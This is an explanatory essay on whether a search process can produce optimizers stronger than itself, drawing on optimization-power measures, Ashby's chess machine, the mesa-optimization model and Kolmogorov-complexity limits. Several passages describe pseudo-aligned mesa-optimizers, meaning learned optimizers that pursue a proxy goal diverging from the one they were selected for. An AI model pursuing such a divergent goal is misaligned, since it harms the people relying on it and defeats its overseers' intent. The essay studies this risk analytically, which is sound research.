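# Can a search process reliably produce optimizers more capable than itself?

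## What the question asks and how optimizers can be compared

A search process is any procedure that generates candidates and uses a criterion to choose which to keep. A plant breeder who sows a thousand seeds and saves the ten hardiest plants is running one. Natural selection is another, and so is training a neural network, in which a computer repeatedly adjusts millions of numbers to reduce error. The candidates can be programs that themselves search, such as a chess engine that looks through possible moves or a scheduling program that looks through possible timetables. So a search process might produce a program that is better at searching than the process that found it. People in evolutionary biology, the mathematics of computation and machine learning have asked whether this can happen reliably, but they have not always meant the same thing by "better" or "reliably".

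Suppose a company uses a computer search, rather than programmers, to produce software for finding driving routes. The computer generates a hundred thousand short programs at random and runs each on the same 500 trips across the city. It keeps the hundred programs whose routes take the least driving time, makes altered copies of them, and repeats the process with those. After some weeks it outputs the best program so far, called the found program here. The company's process searched once among programs, while the found program searches among routes every time a driver types in a destination.

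The program that the search finds may also not search at all. A program that simply stored a good answer for each of the 500 trips would have scored just as well. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective represented inside the system. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle, but it isn't an optimizer, because its designer did the searching and the cap does none. The paper calls a found program that is an optimizer a mesa-optimizer, and the search that found it the base optimizer.

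The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky defines optimization by what an observer can predict. On the LessWrong page *Optimization*, which he last edited in May 2026, a process counts as optimizing when its target is easier to predict than its path. For example, it is much easier to predict that the chess program Stockfish will win than to predict its next move. A ball rolling down a rough mountain doesn't qualify, because following each turn of the slope predicts its motion better than assuming it is aiming for the bottom. The stored answers might pass this test, since someone who saw only the routes could predict them well by assuming that something was aiming for quick ones. The question here is about searching, so the structural definition fits it better.

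### Bits, budgets and range

Yudkowsky also proposed a scale. In his essay *Optimization* (2008) he ranked all possible outcomes by preference, took the share of them at least as good as the one achieved, and turned that share into bits:

optimization power = −log₂ (chance that a random pick does at least as well)

*Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) gives an example of measuring optimization in bits. Someone who gets the second best of eight outcomes has hit a target made up of the best two, which counts as 2 bits. Each further bit halves the target, so 20 bits corresponds to a target of about one in a million. *The Search for a Search* (Dembski and Marks, 2010) measures the difficulty of a search in the same way, as the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability that a single random query succeeds.

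Counting in bits has the advantage of showing progress long before anything succeeds. Qin and Zhang (2026) use a related count to measure AI systems in *Agentic System as Compressor*, and they point out that two systems can differ greatly in capability even when both almost always fail. A system that raises its chance of success from 2⁻¹⁰⁰ to 2⁻¹⁰ has gained 90 bits, but it still fails more than 999 times in 1,000.

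The calculation needs a preference ordering and a baseline distribution, which gives the probability of each outcome if nothing were optimizing (Yudkowsky, *Measuring Optimization Power*, 2008). The score depends heavily on the baseline. An ordinary commuter's route may score 20 bits if the baseline includes every legal path between two addresses, even long detours, but only 1 bit if it includes just the routes commuters actually take. Yudkowsky noticed a similar effect in how people judge machines. A solution that comes easily to people seems probable to them, and so unimpressive, though a chimpanzee or a snail might find it very hard. One commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* called the choice of default distribution "the entire problem, basically". Whoever sets the baseline must already have judged, for example, that getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert.

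Shane Legg, later a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, raised a different objection in the comments under Yudkowsky's *Optimization*. A tiny target in a vast space can be trivial to hit if the space slopes smoothly towards it, while a much larger target can be practically out of reach if the space has no helpful structure. A commenter in *How to measure optimisation power* (2012), a LessWrong discussion, compared two problems. One is to find the number y that makes x + y equal z, which only takes subtraction. The other is to find truth values that satisfy a logical formula, and nobody knows a polynomial-time method for that, meaning one whose running time stays below some fixed power of the formula's length. Yet both problems can be set up so that a random guess has the same chance of success, and then solving either one counts for the same number of bits.

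Yudkowsky answered that the difficulty of a problem and the power exerted in solving it are separate quantities. The programmers of the chess computer Deep Blue made one fixed effort and could afterwards win as many games as they liked at the press of a button. He would compare Deep Blue with Kasparov, the champion it played, and the programmers with natural selection. I think Legg's point still holds for any count that ignores structure, but Yudkowsky's answer does settle that the scale should be used to compare two systems on the same problem, with the same baseline. The route company's process gained its bits by searching among programs, and the program it found gains its bits by searching among routes, so the two totals cannot be compared. A fair test would give the process a trip directly, let it generate and alter routes by trial and error, and compare its best route with the found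 program's.

Measuring optimizers in bits alone also favours brute force. If time is ignored, exhaustive search, which checks every candidate and returns the best, gets the highest possible score on any finite problem. Yudkowsky proposed dividing optimization power by the resources used, and on that basis he called evolution stupid by human standards, since engineers need far less time and material. But a program that does almost nothing can score highest on this ratio if it uses almost no resources. It is safer to fix a budget of time, memory or trials and compare what programs achieve within it. Measured this way, a program's capability per unit of resources depends on the budget, so exhaustive search given ten minutes and exhaustive search given ten years are different competitors, as noted in the 2012 discussion.

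Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, left resources out of their definition and considered adding them "either superfluous, or wrong". After surveying some 70 informal definitions, they defined intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Their formula covers every environment that a computer could simulate and gives more weight to the simpler ones. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) acknowledges that this definition is theoretical and unsuited to evaluating real agents directly. A cruder measure of breadth is a program's range, the set of problems it can solve given enough time. Two programs may each solve problems that the other can't, in which case neither has the wider range.

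These measures can rank the same programs differently. Suppose a trip has 2²⁰ possible routes, a little over a million, and the baseline picks one at random. An exhaustive search checks 1,000 routes a second, in an order unrelated to their quality, and takes about 17 minutes to return the best. A planner built on rules of thumb returns one of the best 16 routes in a tenth of a second. A table stores the best route for every trip in one city.

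| Program | Bits, no time limit | Bits within 0.1 seconds | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exhaustive search | 20 | about 7 | any problem with finitely many answers and a way to score them |
| Rule-of-thumb planner | 16 | 16 | road maps |
| Stored table | 20 | 20 | one city |

With no time limit, the exhaustive search beats the planner by 4 bits. With a tenth of a second each, the exhaustive search checks only 100 routes and loses by about 9 bits. It has a wider range than the planner in both cases. The table scores at least as many bits as either, although it is not an optimizer. If a search process is slow and very broad like the exhaustive search, and the program it finds is like the planner, then the program is more capable than the search process when time is short, but does not have a wider range.

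### What "reliably" can mean

In the simplest sense, a search is reliable if it succeeds on most runs. The route company could start its process a hundred times from different random programs and count how often it produced a good route-finder.

Someone must also be able to tell whether the process has succeeded, which is separate from how often it succeeds. A dependable test for strength can make up for a low success rate. If a process finds a strong program on only one run in 1,000, the company can repeat it until a program passes the test, which takes 1,000 runs on average and about 4,600 for a 99% chance. Without the test, the company would have no way to pick out the good programs from those 4,600 runs.

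Lastly, "reliably" may mean that the found program pursues the aim for which the process selected it. Suppose the shortest route was also the quickest on all 500 test trips. The company selected for driving time, but the program it found minimizes distance. The program's record is perfect until roadworks cause a jam on the short route through the centre. It then sends drivers into the jam, though it is still as good as before at finding the shortest route. Hubinger and colleagues call such an optimizer pseudo-aligned, because its objective agrees with the base optimizer's on past data but not robustly on new data. A process could produce strong optimizers on every run, each easy to recognise as strong, and still be unreliable in this sense.

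### Program length, simplicity and the universal prior

Several arguments about what a search can output treat programs as strings of bits and measure them by length. They rely on the universal machine, an idealised computer that can imitate any other. *Principles of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI* (2011) explains that for every computing machine there is a fixed string that, when placed before the input, makes the universal machine produce that machine's output. A program is then an input string, and its length is the number of bits in it.

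The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs x. Hutter (2007), in *Algorithmic Information Theory*, gives the example of a string with the short description "32 repetitions of '01'". A patternless 64-bit string has no description much shorter than itself. Most strings are like that, because there are 2ⁿ strings of length n but fewer than 2ⁿ⁻¹⁰ programs more than ten bits shorter than n. Fewer than one string in 1,000 can therefore have a program that saves more than ten bits. Changing from one universal machine to another shifts K by at most a constant that does not depend on the string. No program computes K for every string, though one can approach it from above by finding shorter and shorter programs. A program is itself a string, so it also has a Kolmogorov complexity, which can be far below its length.

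Ray Solomonoff used program length in the 1960s to define a general method of prediction. Feed a universal machine with coin flips in place of a written program. The chance that the flips spell out one particular program of ℓ bits is 2^(−ℓ), so short programs turn up far more often than long ones. The universal prior M(x) is the chance that the machine's output begins with x:

M(x) = the sum of 2^(−ℓ(p)) over all programs p whose output begins with x

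Here ℓ(p) is the length of p, and the sum runs over minimal programs, which have no unread bits at the end. *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* (Troiani and Murfet, 2026) describes the likely strings as those with many short explanations. Solomonoff induction predicts the next bit by dividing the prior of the string with that bit added by the prior of the string seen so far.

Suppose only two programs have outputs beginning 0101. The shorter is 10 bits long and prints 01 over and over. The longer is 13 bits long and prints 0101 followed by only 1s. Their weights are 1/1,024, or 8/8,192, and 1/8,192. M(0101) is the sum, 9/8,192. Only the shorter program prints 0 next, so M(01010) is 8/8,192 and the predicted chance of a 0 is 8/9. If the next bit is 1 instead, the shorter program is ruled out and only the longer one still has weight.

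On a real universal machine, infinitely many programs contribute to M. *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (2025) explains that M is not computable, but that computable procedures can approximate it ever more closely. M is attractive as an ideal because it is general. *Applications of Algorithmic Probability to the Philosophy of Mind* (2014) notes that when the data come from any computable probability distribution, M's total expected prediction error is finite. And for any machine that generates strings from coin flips, M gives each string at least 2^(−ℓ) times the probability that the machine gives it, where ℓ is the length of the machine's description. M's total prediction loss, measured in bits, therefore exceeds that of a specialised predictor by at most the length of the predictor's description.

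It also matters whether a search is closed, meaning that it receives no data or random bits from outside once it has started. The route company's process is closed if its initial code includes the city map, the 500 trips, and the pseudo-random number generator with its starting value. It becomes open if it reads live traffic data or draws on a physical source of noise. Natural selection is open because mutations and changes in the environment keep coming in.

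Some argue that a search can produce an optimizer more capable than itself because selection requires only a test of results, not an understanding of how the winner works. One objection is that a closed search cannot output a program containing more information than the search already held, up to a small constant. Another is that a procedure such as Levin search, which runs all programs in parallel, already includes whatever it will find and so cannot be weaker than its own output. Dembski and Marks appeal to the no-free-lunch theorems, which state that all search strategies perform equally well on average without prior information about the target or the search space. Some sceptics accept that strong programs exist but doubt that a weak process can recognise one. Hubinger and colleagues raise the possibility that the optimizer will competently pursue a goal other than the one it was selected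 to serve. People also disagree about whether the gains compound or taper off once the programs found by the search take over the searching.

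## The case that selection can outdo itself

Chess programs have beaten their programmers many times, so a machine can be better at a task than its designer. This can seem impossible, because everything the machine does follows from what the designer put into it. W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist and a pioneer of cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), took up this objection in a 1952 paper, which the online archive ashby.info lists as *Can a Mechanical Chess-player Outplay its Designer?* People still disagree about where the extra ability comes from, and Ashby's explanation is a good place to start because it is simple.

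### A machine that outplays its designer

Krippendorff explains in *Intelligence Amplification*, a short dictionary entry on Ashby's idea, that a machine can play no better than its programmer if the programmer writes down the good move for every position. In Ashby's machine, a random source instead supplies moves or ways of playing that the designer may never have considered. Wins and losses select among them, and a memory keeps what has won, so the machine starts later games better equipped than earlier ones.

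Suppose the designer is an average chess player who writes a program that judges positions by adding up points. The designer doesn't know how many points a bishop should count for compared with a knight, or how many to take off for an exposed king, and the program contains 20 such numbers. The program changes one of them at random, plays a few hundred games against the previous version, and keeps the change if the new version wins clearly more than half. After thousands of rounds, the numbers may well be better than any the designer could have chosen. The designer needed to know the rules, including what counts as checkmate, but not how much a bishop is worth.

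Krippendorff describes the general design as a loop between two systems. One generates descriptions of possible actions, and the other selects among them, better than chance, using an external criterion. The loop stops when an option meets the criterion. The designer chooses the criterion and builds the machine, but does not need to know the full range of alternatives.

Before Ashby, Scientific American's *To Beat a Computer at Chess, Prevent It from Learning* (1950) suggested that a chess machine "might well defeat the program designer". But Ashby saw chess as one case of something more general. The index to his notebooks, ashby.info's *Chess*, shows that in 1951 he filed both chess and evolution under "information amplifier".

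Ashby also presented the argument in 1952 at the Ninth Macy Conference, one of a series of meetings on cybernetics. Two engineers there, Julian Bigelow and Jerome Wiesner, objected that randomness adds no information and that the machine could do as well by trying the possibilities systematically.

Both objections are right about the dice. A random source produces plenty of variety, but its output is unrelated to chess, so it can't favour good moves over bad ones. A machine that works through a list also has the advantage of never trying the same thing twice. Finding the ace of spades in a shuffled pack takes 26.5 cards on average if you turn them over one at a time, and 52 if you put each wrong card back and reshuffle. Randomness is useful in practice because a fixed order may happen to put all the good candidates last, but the argument doesn't depend on randomness.

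But neither objection shows that the machine can't outplay its designer. If systematic trial does as well as random trial, then a machine without dice can outplay its designer too. The objections correct Ashby's account of where the improvement comes from, but both sides paid too little attention to the result of the game. Before the two versions play, nobody knows which set of numbers is better. The rules of chess determine which version is stronger, and playing the games gives the machine evidence of this that came from neither the designer nor the dice.

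The result of a game carries little information. If wins and losses are equally likely and there are no draws, one game gives one bit, the answer to one yes-or-no question. If only one new version in 1,000 can beat the current one, a trial gives about 0.01 bits on average, because nearly every trial fails, as expected. So a design that takes 1,000 bits to specify needs at least 1,000 games, and usually far more. A loss also doesn't show which move caused it. Ashby warned in a 1951 notebook summary that eliminating wrong moves at chess "may eliminate too much". A player that rejected every move from every lost game would throw out many good ones.

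Ashby thought that selection had to come from somewhere. He compared an amplifier of selection to a crane, whose driver only moves a lever while the engine lifts the load. In the same way, a person can make a small selection that sets off a much larger one. One of his examples was a water bath that needs its temperature corrected up or down 100 times a day, which comes to 36,500 one-bit choices a year. If building a thermostat takes 1,000 bits of selection, the builder gets about 36 times as much selection out in the first year as went in. The thermostat can do this because it reads the temperature at each moment, while its builder never has to know the temperature.

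### When an inner optimizer pays for itself

The thermostat is worth building because the same device makes every correction. Hubinger and colleagues apply similar reasoning to search processes. They start from the premise that reaching a given level of performance always takes some minimum number of bits of optimization power. The base optimizer can do this work in advance by tuning the program it finds, or the program can do it at run time by searching for a good action in the case at hand.

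A search process has nothing to gain from finding an optimizer for a task like tic-tac-toe, which a few simple rules are enough to play perfectly. But chess and Go have far too many positions for anyone to prepare an answer to each. The leading chess and Go programs that Hubinger and colleagues cited in 2019 searched through possible continuations during play. During a game, a program has to find a good move only for the current position, while the process that trained it had to prepare it for every position that might arise.

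Their model makes the trade-off explicit. Suppose the route company from the previous section expands to N cities, whose roads are so different that nothing learned in one city helps in another. Its search process can apply P bits of optimization power in total. If it spends all of them on fitting the program to particular cities, each city gets P/N bits. But the process can also spend some of its bits on finding a program that searches for routes itself. Let x be the number of bits that this program applies in whichever city it runs, and let f(x) be the number of bits that the process must spend to find such a program. Then

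bits per city = (P − f(x)) / N + x

Hubinger and colleagues assume that the process arrives at the value of x that maximizes this total, with f(x) no greater than P. They don't specify f. If, for example, P is 1,000 and each bit of inner optimization takes 20 bits to find, then f(x) = 20x and x can be at most 50.

| Number of cities | Bits per city, no inner optimizer (x = 0) | x = 25 | x = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
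| 10 | 100 | 75 | 50 |
| 20 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 50 | 20 | 35 | 50 |

With 10 cities, the company does best without an inner optimizer. Twenty bits of tuning, spread over 10 cities, add 2 bits to each, while the same 20 bits add only 1 bit of inner optimization. With 50 cities, 20 bits of tuning add only 0.4 bits to each city, so the process should put everything into the inner optimizer. Each city then gets 50 bits instead of the 20 it would get from tuning alone. The break-even point is 20 cities. In general, another bit of inner optimization is worth adding as long as finding it takes fewer bits than there are cities.

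Across all 50 cities, the found program applies 2,500 bits, although the process that found it used only 1,000. With 1,000 cities the total would be 50,000 bits, while tuning alone would give each city 1 bit. The strongest form of the claim that selection can outdo itself is that a search process has to find an optimizer only once, and the optimizer can then work on any number of problems, including ones that never came up during the search.

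The 2,500-bit total, however, includes the same 50-bit ability 50 times, just as Ashby counted every correction that the thermostat made. It is more informative to compare the 50 bits from delegating with the 20 bits from tuning, a difference of 30 bits, because both figures are for the same task in the same city.

The model also leaves out the computation needed to run the inner optimizer, although Hubinger and colleagues note that computing power sets a ceiling on x. To get its 50 bits by brute force, the found program would have to check about 2⁵⁰ options, or a million billion, for each trip. At a million options a second, this would take around 36 years. So an x of 50 is realistic only if the program can rule out nearly all the bad options without checking them.

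Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model with many questionable simplifications. One is that every kind of instance needs a completely distinct policy, or way of behaving. Real cities have a lot in common, and a rule such as "prefer main roads for long trips" helps in nearly all of them. If all the tuning went into shared rules like this, each city would get the full benefit, and the total would be 1,000 − 20x + x, or 1,000 − 19x. The best x would then be 0, however many cities there were. Diversity favours an inner optimizer only to the extent that ready-made rules don't carry over between cases.

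The argument also assumes that f(x), the number of bits of selection needed to find an x-bit optimizer, doesn't depend on how many kinds of instance the optimizer must handle. Hubinger and colleagues defend this on the ground that optimization is a general algorithm that looks much the same wherever it is applied, though they accept that f(x) won't be completely independent of the environment. The result is quite sensitive to this assumption. Suppose the program needed some special knowledge of each city, so that each additional city added just one bit to the selection needed per bit of inner optimization. Then f(x) would be (20 + N)x, the total would be (1,000 − 20x)/N, and the best x would again be 0 for any number of cities.

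This seems to me the assumption that carries the most weight, and the truth probably lies somewhere between the two cases.

A program that generates options and compares them can have the same basic structure in every city. But fast methods usually exploit some particular feature of a problem. For example, a fast method for solving logical formulas with two terms in each clause doesn't work when the clauses have three. An inner optimizer that had to be fast everywhere might therefore need a lot of special knowledge.

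The model also assumes that the found program can identify its options, predict their outcomes and score them by the right standard. A route planner with an outdated map can search just as thoroughly and still send drivers to a closed bridge. Scoring routes by the wrong standard is a separate problem, covered in a later section.

### Short programs and slow ones

Hubinger and colleagues give another argument that search can produce inner optimizers, and this one doesn't require a diverse environment. Search processes in machine learning tend to favour simple programs over complicated ones that score equally well. Good behaviour can be very complicated to write out in full, but a short program can often find it by searching.

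Their example is a program that must output a path through a single long maze. Suppose the path passes 10,000 junctions, with two ways to go at each. A program that stores every turn needs about 10,000 bits. A general program that finds the path by exploring the maze might take 250 characters of code, or 2,000 bits. A process that strongly preferred short programs would choose the path-finder. Under the universal prior, where each additional bit of length halves a program's weight, the path-finder would count 2⁸⁰⁰⁰ times as much as the stored list. The process would then have found a program that solves every maze, despite testing candidates on only one.

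In the earlier model, with only one kind of instance, an inner optimizer has no advantage unless each bit of it takes less than one bit to find. Here the advantage comes from the preference for short programs. But some tasks have nothing to compress, such as learning labels assigned to pictures at random. A short program also need not search. A program that always follows the wall on one side will get through any maze whose walls are all connected, and it is probably shorter than the path-finder.

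*Risks from Learned Optimization* treats the preference for simplicity as close to universal among search processes. A LessWrong post from August 2022, *Gradient descent doesn’t select for inner search*, replies that this preference is for the wrong kind of simplicity (gradient descent is the usual method of training neural networks). The compression argument measures simplicity by program length, which ignores running time. The post gives the example of bogosort, which shuffles a list until it happens to be in order. Bogosort may well be the shortest sorting program, but a list of 20 items has about 2.4 billion billion possible orders, so sorting it at a billion shuffles a second would take about 77 years on average.

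According to the post, people find the compression argument convincing partly because human programmers prefer short programs, since their own time costs more than the computer's. Gradient descent works under different constraints. The network's size fixes the amount of computation in advance, at perhaps 50 sequential steps of 100 million multiplications each, and training looks for the settings that give the best approximate answer within that limit. If the network uses some of this computation to compare options, it has less left for a better rule for choosing directly.

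A rough calculation shows how tight such a budget could be. If the network runs for 50 steps of 100 million multiplications each, it has 5 billion in total. If evaluating one option took 50 million, the network could evaluate 100 options. Picking the best of 100 random options gives about 7 bits, far fewer than the 50 bits in the worked example.

Hubinger and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection. They expect a penalty on program length to favour inner optimizers and a penalty on running time to work against them, because a search process can make its program faster by doing more of the work beforehand. They also speculate that, among the circuits (fixed arrangements of logic gates) that solve a given problem, neither the one with the fewest gates nor the one with the shortest chain of gates from input to output is ever an optimizer.

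The 2022 post concedes that in randomly generated mazes there may be no shortcut that beats searching, and a preference for simplicity could then determine which program is selected. It also concedes that evolution is under more pressure to compress than gradient descent is, because a genome has to specify a brain indirectly and in limited space. The argument covers only programs that evaluate many candidates before choosing one, so it doesn't rule out programs that pursue an objective by continual correction, as a thermostat does.

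The AI safety researcher John Wentworth, whose arguments the post criticises, answered in the comments that checking options one by one is only the crudest kind of search. He defines a general search process as anything that takes a problem from a broad class and returns a plan that solves it. Such a process can use tricks that work on a wide range of problems. For example, a route planner can ignore buildings and use the straight-line distance to the destination to decide which roads to explore first. People working on a hard problem spend most of their effort on subproblems and analogies, and very little on comparing complete solutions. The post's author replied that someone who considers only a few dozen possibilities is not doing much searching.

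This dispute is partly about the word "search" and partly about the factual question of how much general-purpose tricks can save. If they save a lot, then a small amount of code and a modest budget can produce many bits of optimization, and Wentworth is right that the reply attacks a weak version of the argument. If they save little, trained programs will mostly consist of specialised rules. Another commenter expected a mixture, in which a network learns many rules about what usually works and uses them to search more efficiently.

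Which of them is right matters less for the broader question, because a bundle of well-tuned rules can also be far more capable within a fixed budget than the slow process that produced it. Ashby's chess player gets better by adjusting the points for its pieces, whether or not it looks further ahead. But a bundle of rules lacks the reuse that gave 2,500 bits for 1,000, since each rule helps only where it applies.

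### Getting there by small steps

A search process may be unable to find an inner optimizer, even if that optimizer would be the best program available. Most training methods are local, meaning they make small changes to the current program and keep those that help. Hubinger and colleagues call a program reachable if a path of such changes leads to it, with performance rising more or less all the way. But a large part of an optimizer may have to be in place before it helps at all.

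The example with 50 cities can show this if f(x) changes. Suppose that an inner optimizer needs 900 bits of groundwork before it does anything, and then 2 more for each bit of optimization it performs, so that f(x) = 900 + 2x. A process with 1,000 bits can reach x = 50, which gives each city 50 bits, compared with 20 without an inner optimizer. But a process that has just finished the groundwork has used 900 bits with no benefit yet, and the remaining 100, if used for tuning, give each city only 2. Performance falls from 20 to 2 before it rises to 50, so a process that accepts only improvements would never start the groundwork.

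How serious this problem is depends on whether each part is useful by itself. Suppose an optimizer has five parts, and a random change has a one in 1,024 chance of getting a given part right. If each part helps by itself, the process can find and keep them one after another in about 5,000 tries. If nothing works until all five are present, it needs about 2⁵⁰ tries, the same million billion as before. A 1961 summary in Ashby's notebooks makes the same point, that knowing intermediate goals in a search "can cut the time fabulously".

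The route company's process might do this in small steps. A program that outputs a single route gains nothing from a routine that estimates driving times or a routine that proposes a second route, because it needs both to compare routes. So there is one difficult step, in which both routines appear together or one survives for some other reason until the other appears. After that, every improvement helps. Proposing three routes is better than two, and more accurate time estimates make each comparison more useful.

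Some features of the search process make such steps easier. Hubinger and colleagues expect inner optimizers to be more likely when the process can choose from a wide range of programs, and when those programs can store and reuse intermediate results. A table that learns a separate output for every input cannot become an optimizer, however long training lasts. Programmers can also write the search routine themselves and use training only to learn how to evaluate positions, as they did for the chess and Go programs. Training then doesn't have to discover how to search, but part of the resulting program's strength was there before training began.

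## The argument that a program cannot output more than it contains

A closed search receives nothing from outside once it has started, so its starting code determines everything it will output. Some people conclude that such a search cannot improve on itself, however well it selects. Mahoney (2008) made this objection in *Is there a model for RSI?*, a message to the SL4 mailing list: "A Turing machine cannot output a machine of greater algorithmic complexity." A Turing machine is a simple mathematical model of a computer, and algorithmic complexity is another name for Kolmogorov complexity. RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which a program produces a better version of itself, which then does the same.

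Mahoney asked whether anyone had a working model of this, however small. He ruled out genetic algorithms, which make random changes and select by a test that the program did not choose, and programs that receive advice on how to improve. In a later message, quoted in full in *Re: A model of RSI* (Denis, 2008), he explained that self-improvement should use no external information that was not available at the start. He therefore did not count machine learning, human education or evolution, and his objection is aimed at searches that are closed to new outside information.

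Anton Troynikov made a longer version of the argument on Twitter in 2023, and the LessWrong post *Contra Anton on Kolmogorov complexity and recursive self improvement* quotes most of it before replying. Troynikov defines intelligence as the ability to make correct predictions about the world from the available information. He argues that a program that predicts more of the world must express more of the world's complexity and so must be more complex itself. To improve itself, a program would have to output a program more complex than itself, which he considers impossible.

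The argument requires both that a program cannot output a more complex program and that a more capable program must be more complex. The first claim is very nearly true.

### How little complexity a search can add

Take any search process, and count whatever it receives from outside as its input. Write down the shortest program that prints the code of the search, followed by the shortest program that prints the input. In front of both, put a short fixed routine that runs the two programs, feeds the input to the search and prints what the search finds. The whole string is now a program that outputs the found program. A shorter one may exist, but the shortest can't be longer than this, so

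K(found program) ≤ K(search) + K(input) + c

Here c is the length of the fixed routine, including whatever it needs to separate one program from the next, and is the same for every search. A closed search has no input, so the program it finds can exceed the search in complexity by at most c.

Suppose the route company runs its process as a closed search whose starting code is 2 million bits long, and the search outputs a file of 50 million bits. The file's complexity is still at most 2 million bits plus c, because running the starting code again reproduces the file.

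The same goes for Ashby's chess machine. If it draws its changes from a pseudo-random generator, the starting code and the rules of chess fix the result of every game before the first move. Anyone who hasn't run the games would learn something from the results, but they add nothing to the Kolmogorov complexity, which doesn't depend on how long a program runs.

Mahoney's one-line version leaves out the constant, and without it the claim is false. Peter de Blanc, another member of the mailing list, gave the counterexample of a machine that outputs a copy of itself with a model number one higher than its own. Each copy does the same, so the copies are all different. Only finitely many machines are no more complex than the first, so some copy must be more complex than the first. The machine that made the earliest such copy was no more complex than the first, so it output a machine more complex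 than itself.

If each machine can add up to c bits, it might seem that a thousand generations could add a thousand times c. They can't, because there is a shortcut for describing the machine in generation n: give the first machine, and say how many times to repeat the copying. This takes

K(machine n) ≤ K(machine 1) + K(n) + c

and the number n takes at most about log₂ n + 2 log₂ log₂ n + 1 bits to write in a form that marks its own end. For a million generations that is less than 30 bits, and for a billion it is about 41. The growth is real, since a million different machines need a million different descriptions and only 524,287 strings are shorter than 19 bits. Nearly half of the first million machines must therefore have a complexity of at least 19 bits. But it is very slow.

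This derivation holds for any closed sequence in which each program outputs the next, whether the programs are copies or each is better than the last. *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015) summarises a paper in which Mahoney proved a result of this kind. Mahoney represents a goal as a function that gives a score to every number a program might output. A self-improving program is then the first in an endless sequence, where each program outputs a successor that is better at the same goal. The complexity of the nth program grows no faster than log n.

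Yampolskiy infers that self-improving software could gain only very limited knowledge in practice. That follows only if Kolmogorov complexity measures knowledge. The extra log n bits record how many rounds have passed, and they would be the same whether the program had spent those rounds learning chess or counting. Mahoney made a similar point in the message that Denis quotes, conceding that under his definitions a program that rewrites itself is no different from an ordinary program whose output would improve with more time.

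### A ceiling on what the output can predict

One kind of capability does require complexity. Legg (2006), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, considered programs with unlimited time, memory and data that read a sequence of bits and guess the next one. A predictor learns a sequence if, from some point on, all its guesses are right, no matter how many mistakes it made before.

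A simple predictor can learn some very complex sequences. For example, a program that always guesses 0 will learn a sequence that starts with a million patternless bits and then continues with zeros forever. This counts against Troynikov's claim that predicting more of the world's complexity takes a more complex program. But Legg asked how complex a predictor must be to learn every sequence up to a given complexity, and the answer to that question is quite different.

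His proof builds, for any predictor, a sequence on which it is always wrong. Run the predictor on nothing and write down the opposite of its guess. Run it on that bit and write down the opposite of its next guess, and so on. Suppose the predictor guesses 0 first and afterwards guesses that the last bit will repeat:

| Sequence so far | Predictor's guess | Next bit |
|---|---|---|
| (nothing) | 0 | 1 |
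| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 0 | 1 |
| 101 | 1 | 0 |

The result is 101010..., a very simple sequence that this predictor never gets right. A program that generates such a sequence needs only a copy of the predictor and a few instructions for flipping its guesses. The sequence is therefore at most a constant more complex than the predictor:

K(sequence) ≤ K(predictor) + c₁

Now suppose that a predictor learns every sequence of complexity up to n. It doesn't learn the sequence built from its own mistakes, so that sequence must have a complexity greater than n. Putting this together with the inequality gives

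n < K(predictor) + c₁

So a predictor that learns every sequence of complexity up to n must itself have a complexity of about n or more. Legg also showed that about n bits are enough. The predictor stores the number of programs of up to n bits that go on printing forever. It runs all programs of up to n bits in parallel until that many have printed enough output, then predicts with one whose output matches the sequence so far. Without the stored number, it couldn't determine how long to wait for slow programs. Solomonoff induction has a short definition and learns every computable sequence, but it isn't a counterexample, because no program can carry it out.

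A commenter on *Contra Anton* pointed out that Troynikov's argument may be onto something, given Legg's theorem and the fact that complexity cannot grow by more than a constant. The two do combine into a ceiling. The following step is a derivation from them, not a theorem that Legg states. If a closed search outputs a predictor, then K(predictor) ≤ K(search) + c, and so

n < K(search) + c + c₁

A closed search cannot output a program that learns every sequence up to a complexity much greater than the search's own. If the route company's 2-million-bit search were looking for predictors instead, it could never find one that learns all sequences with a complexity of up to 3 million bits, however long it ran. Legg notes that the result extends to agents that choose actions to earn rewards, since they have to predict which actions will be rewarded. For an open search, the limit rises by the complexity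 of the input.

This limit on range holds however long the found program runs, but the program can still have a wider range than the search that found it. The ceiling depends on how complex the search is, not on what the search can predict. A search that only alters and tests route-finders may be unable to predict any sequence, yet the ceiling for its output is still about 2 million bits.

The ceiling also matters only for sequences that take a huge number of steps to compute. Legg shows that one short predictor learns every sequence for which some program produces the nth bit in fewer than 2ⁿ steps once n is large enough. The predictor runs all programs of up to n bits for 2ⁿ⁺¹ steps each and follows the first one that matches the bits seen so far. Any sequence it cannot learn must have infinitely many bits that take at least 2ⁿ steps to produce, where n is the bit's position. If the 100th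 bit were one of them, a computer doing a billion billion steps a second would need about 40,000 years to reach it. Legg adds that 2ⁿ could be replaced by a much faster-growing function, such as 2 to the power of 2ⁿ.

The same theorem limits a search that accepts only candidates with a mathematical proof of their quality. Such a search could be a program that goes through every proof in some formal system and outputs the first predictor that provably learns all sequences up to complexity n. The program contains only the rules of the system and the number n, so its complexity grows like log n. If it succeeded, its output would have a complexity of at least about n, which is impossible for large n. So above some threshold no such proof exists, even though such predictors exist. Legg puts the threshold at around 1,000 bits for reasonable choices of the system and the machine.

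### Why a better program need not be more complex

Legg's theorem gives an upper bound on what a program of a given complexity can do. The argument against self-improvement depends on a different claim, that a program can't get better unless its complexity rises. Yudkowsky's essay *Complexity and Intelligence* shows the flaw in this claim using the halting problem, which is to tell whether a given program will ever stop. A proof similar to Legg's shows that no program can solve the halting problem for all programs much more complex than itself. But a program that becomes more complex won't necessarily solve more cases, because, as Yudkowsky points out, most programs come nowhere near their upper bound. He writes that he would "drop dead of shock" if a Turing machine with 500 internal states solved the problem for all machines with up to 50.

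Random bits are the clearest counterexample. Adding a million of them to a program will almost certainly raise its complexity by about a million bits, but the program will be no better if it ignores them and probably much worse if they overwrite its instructions.

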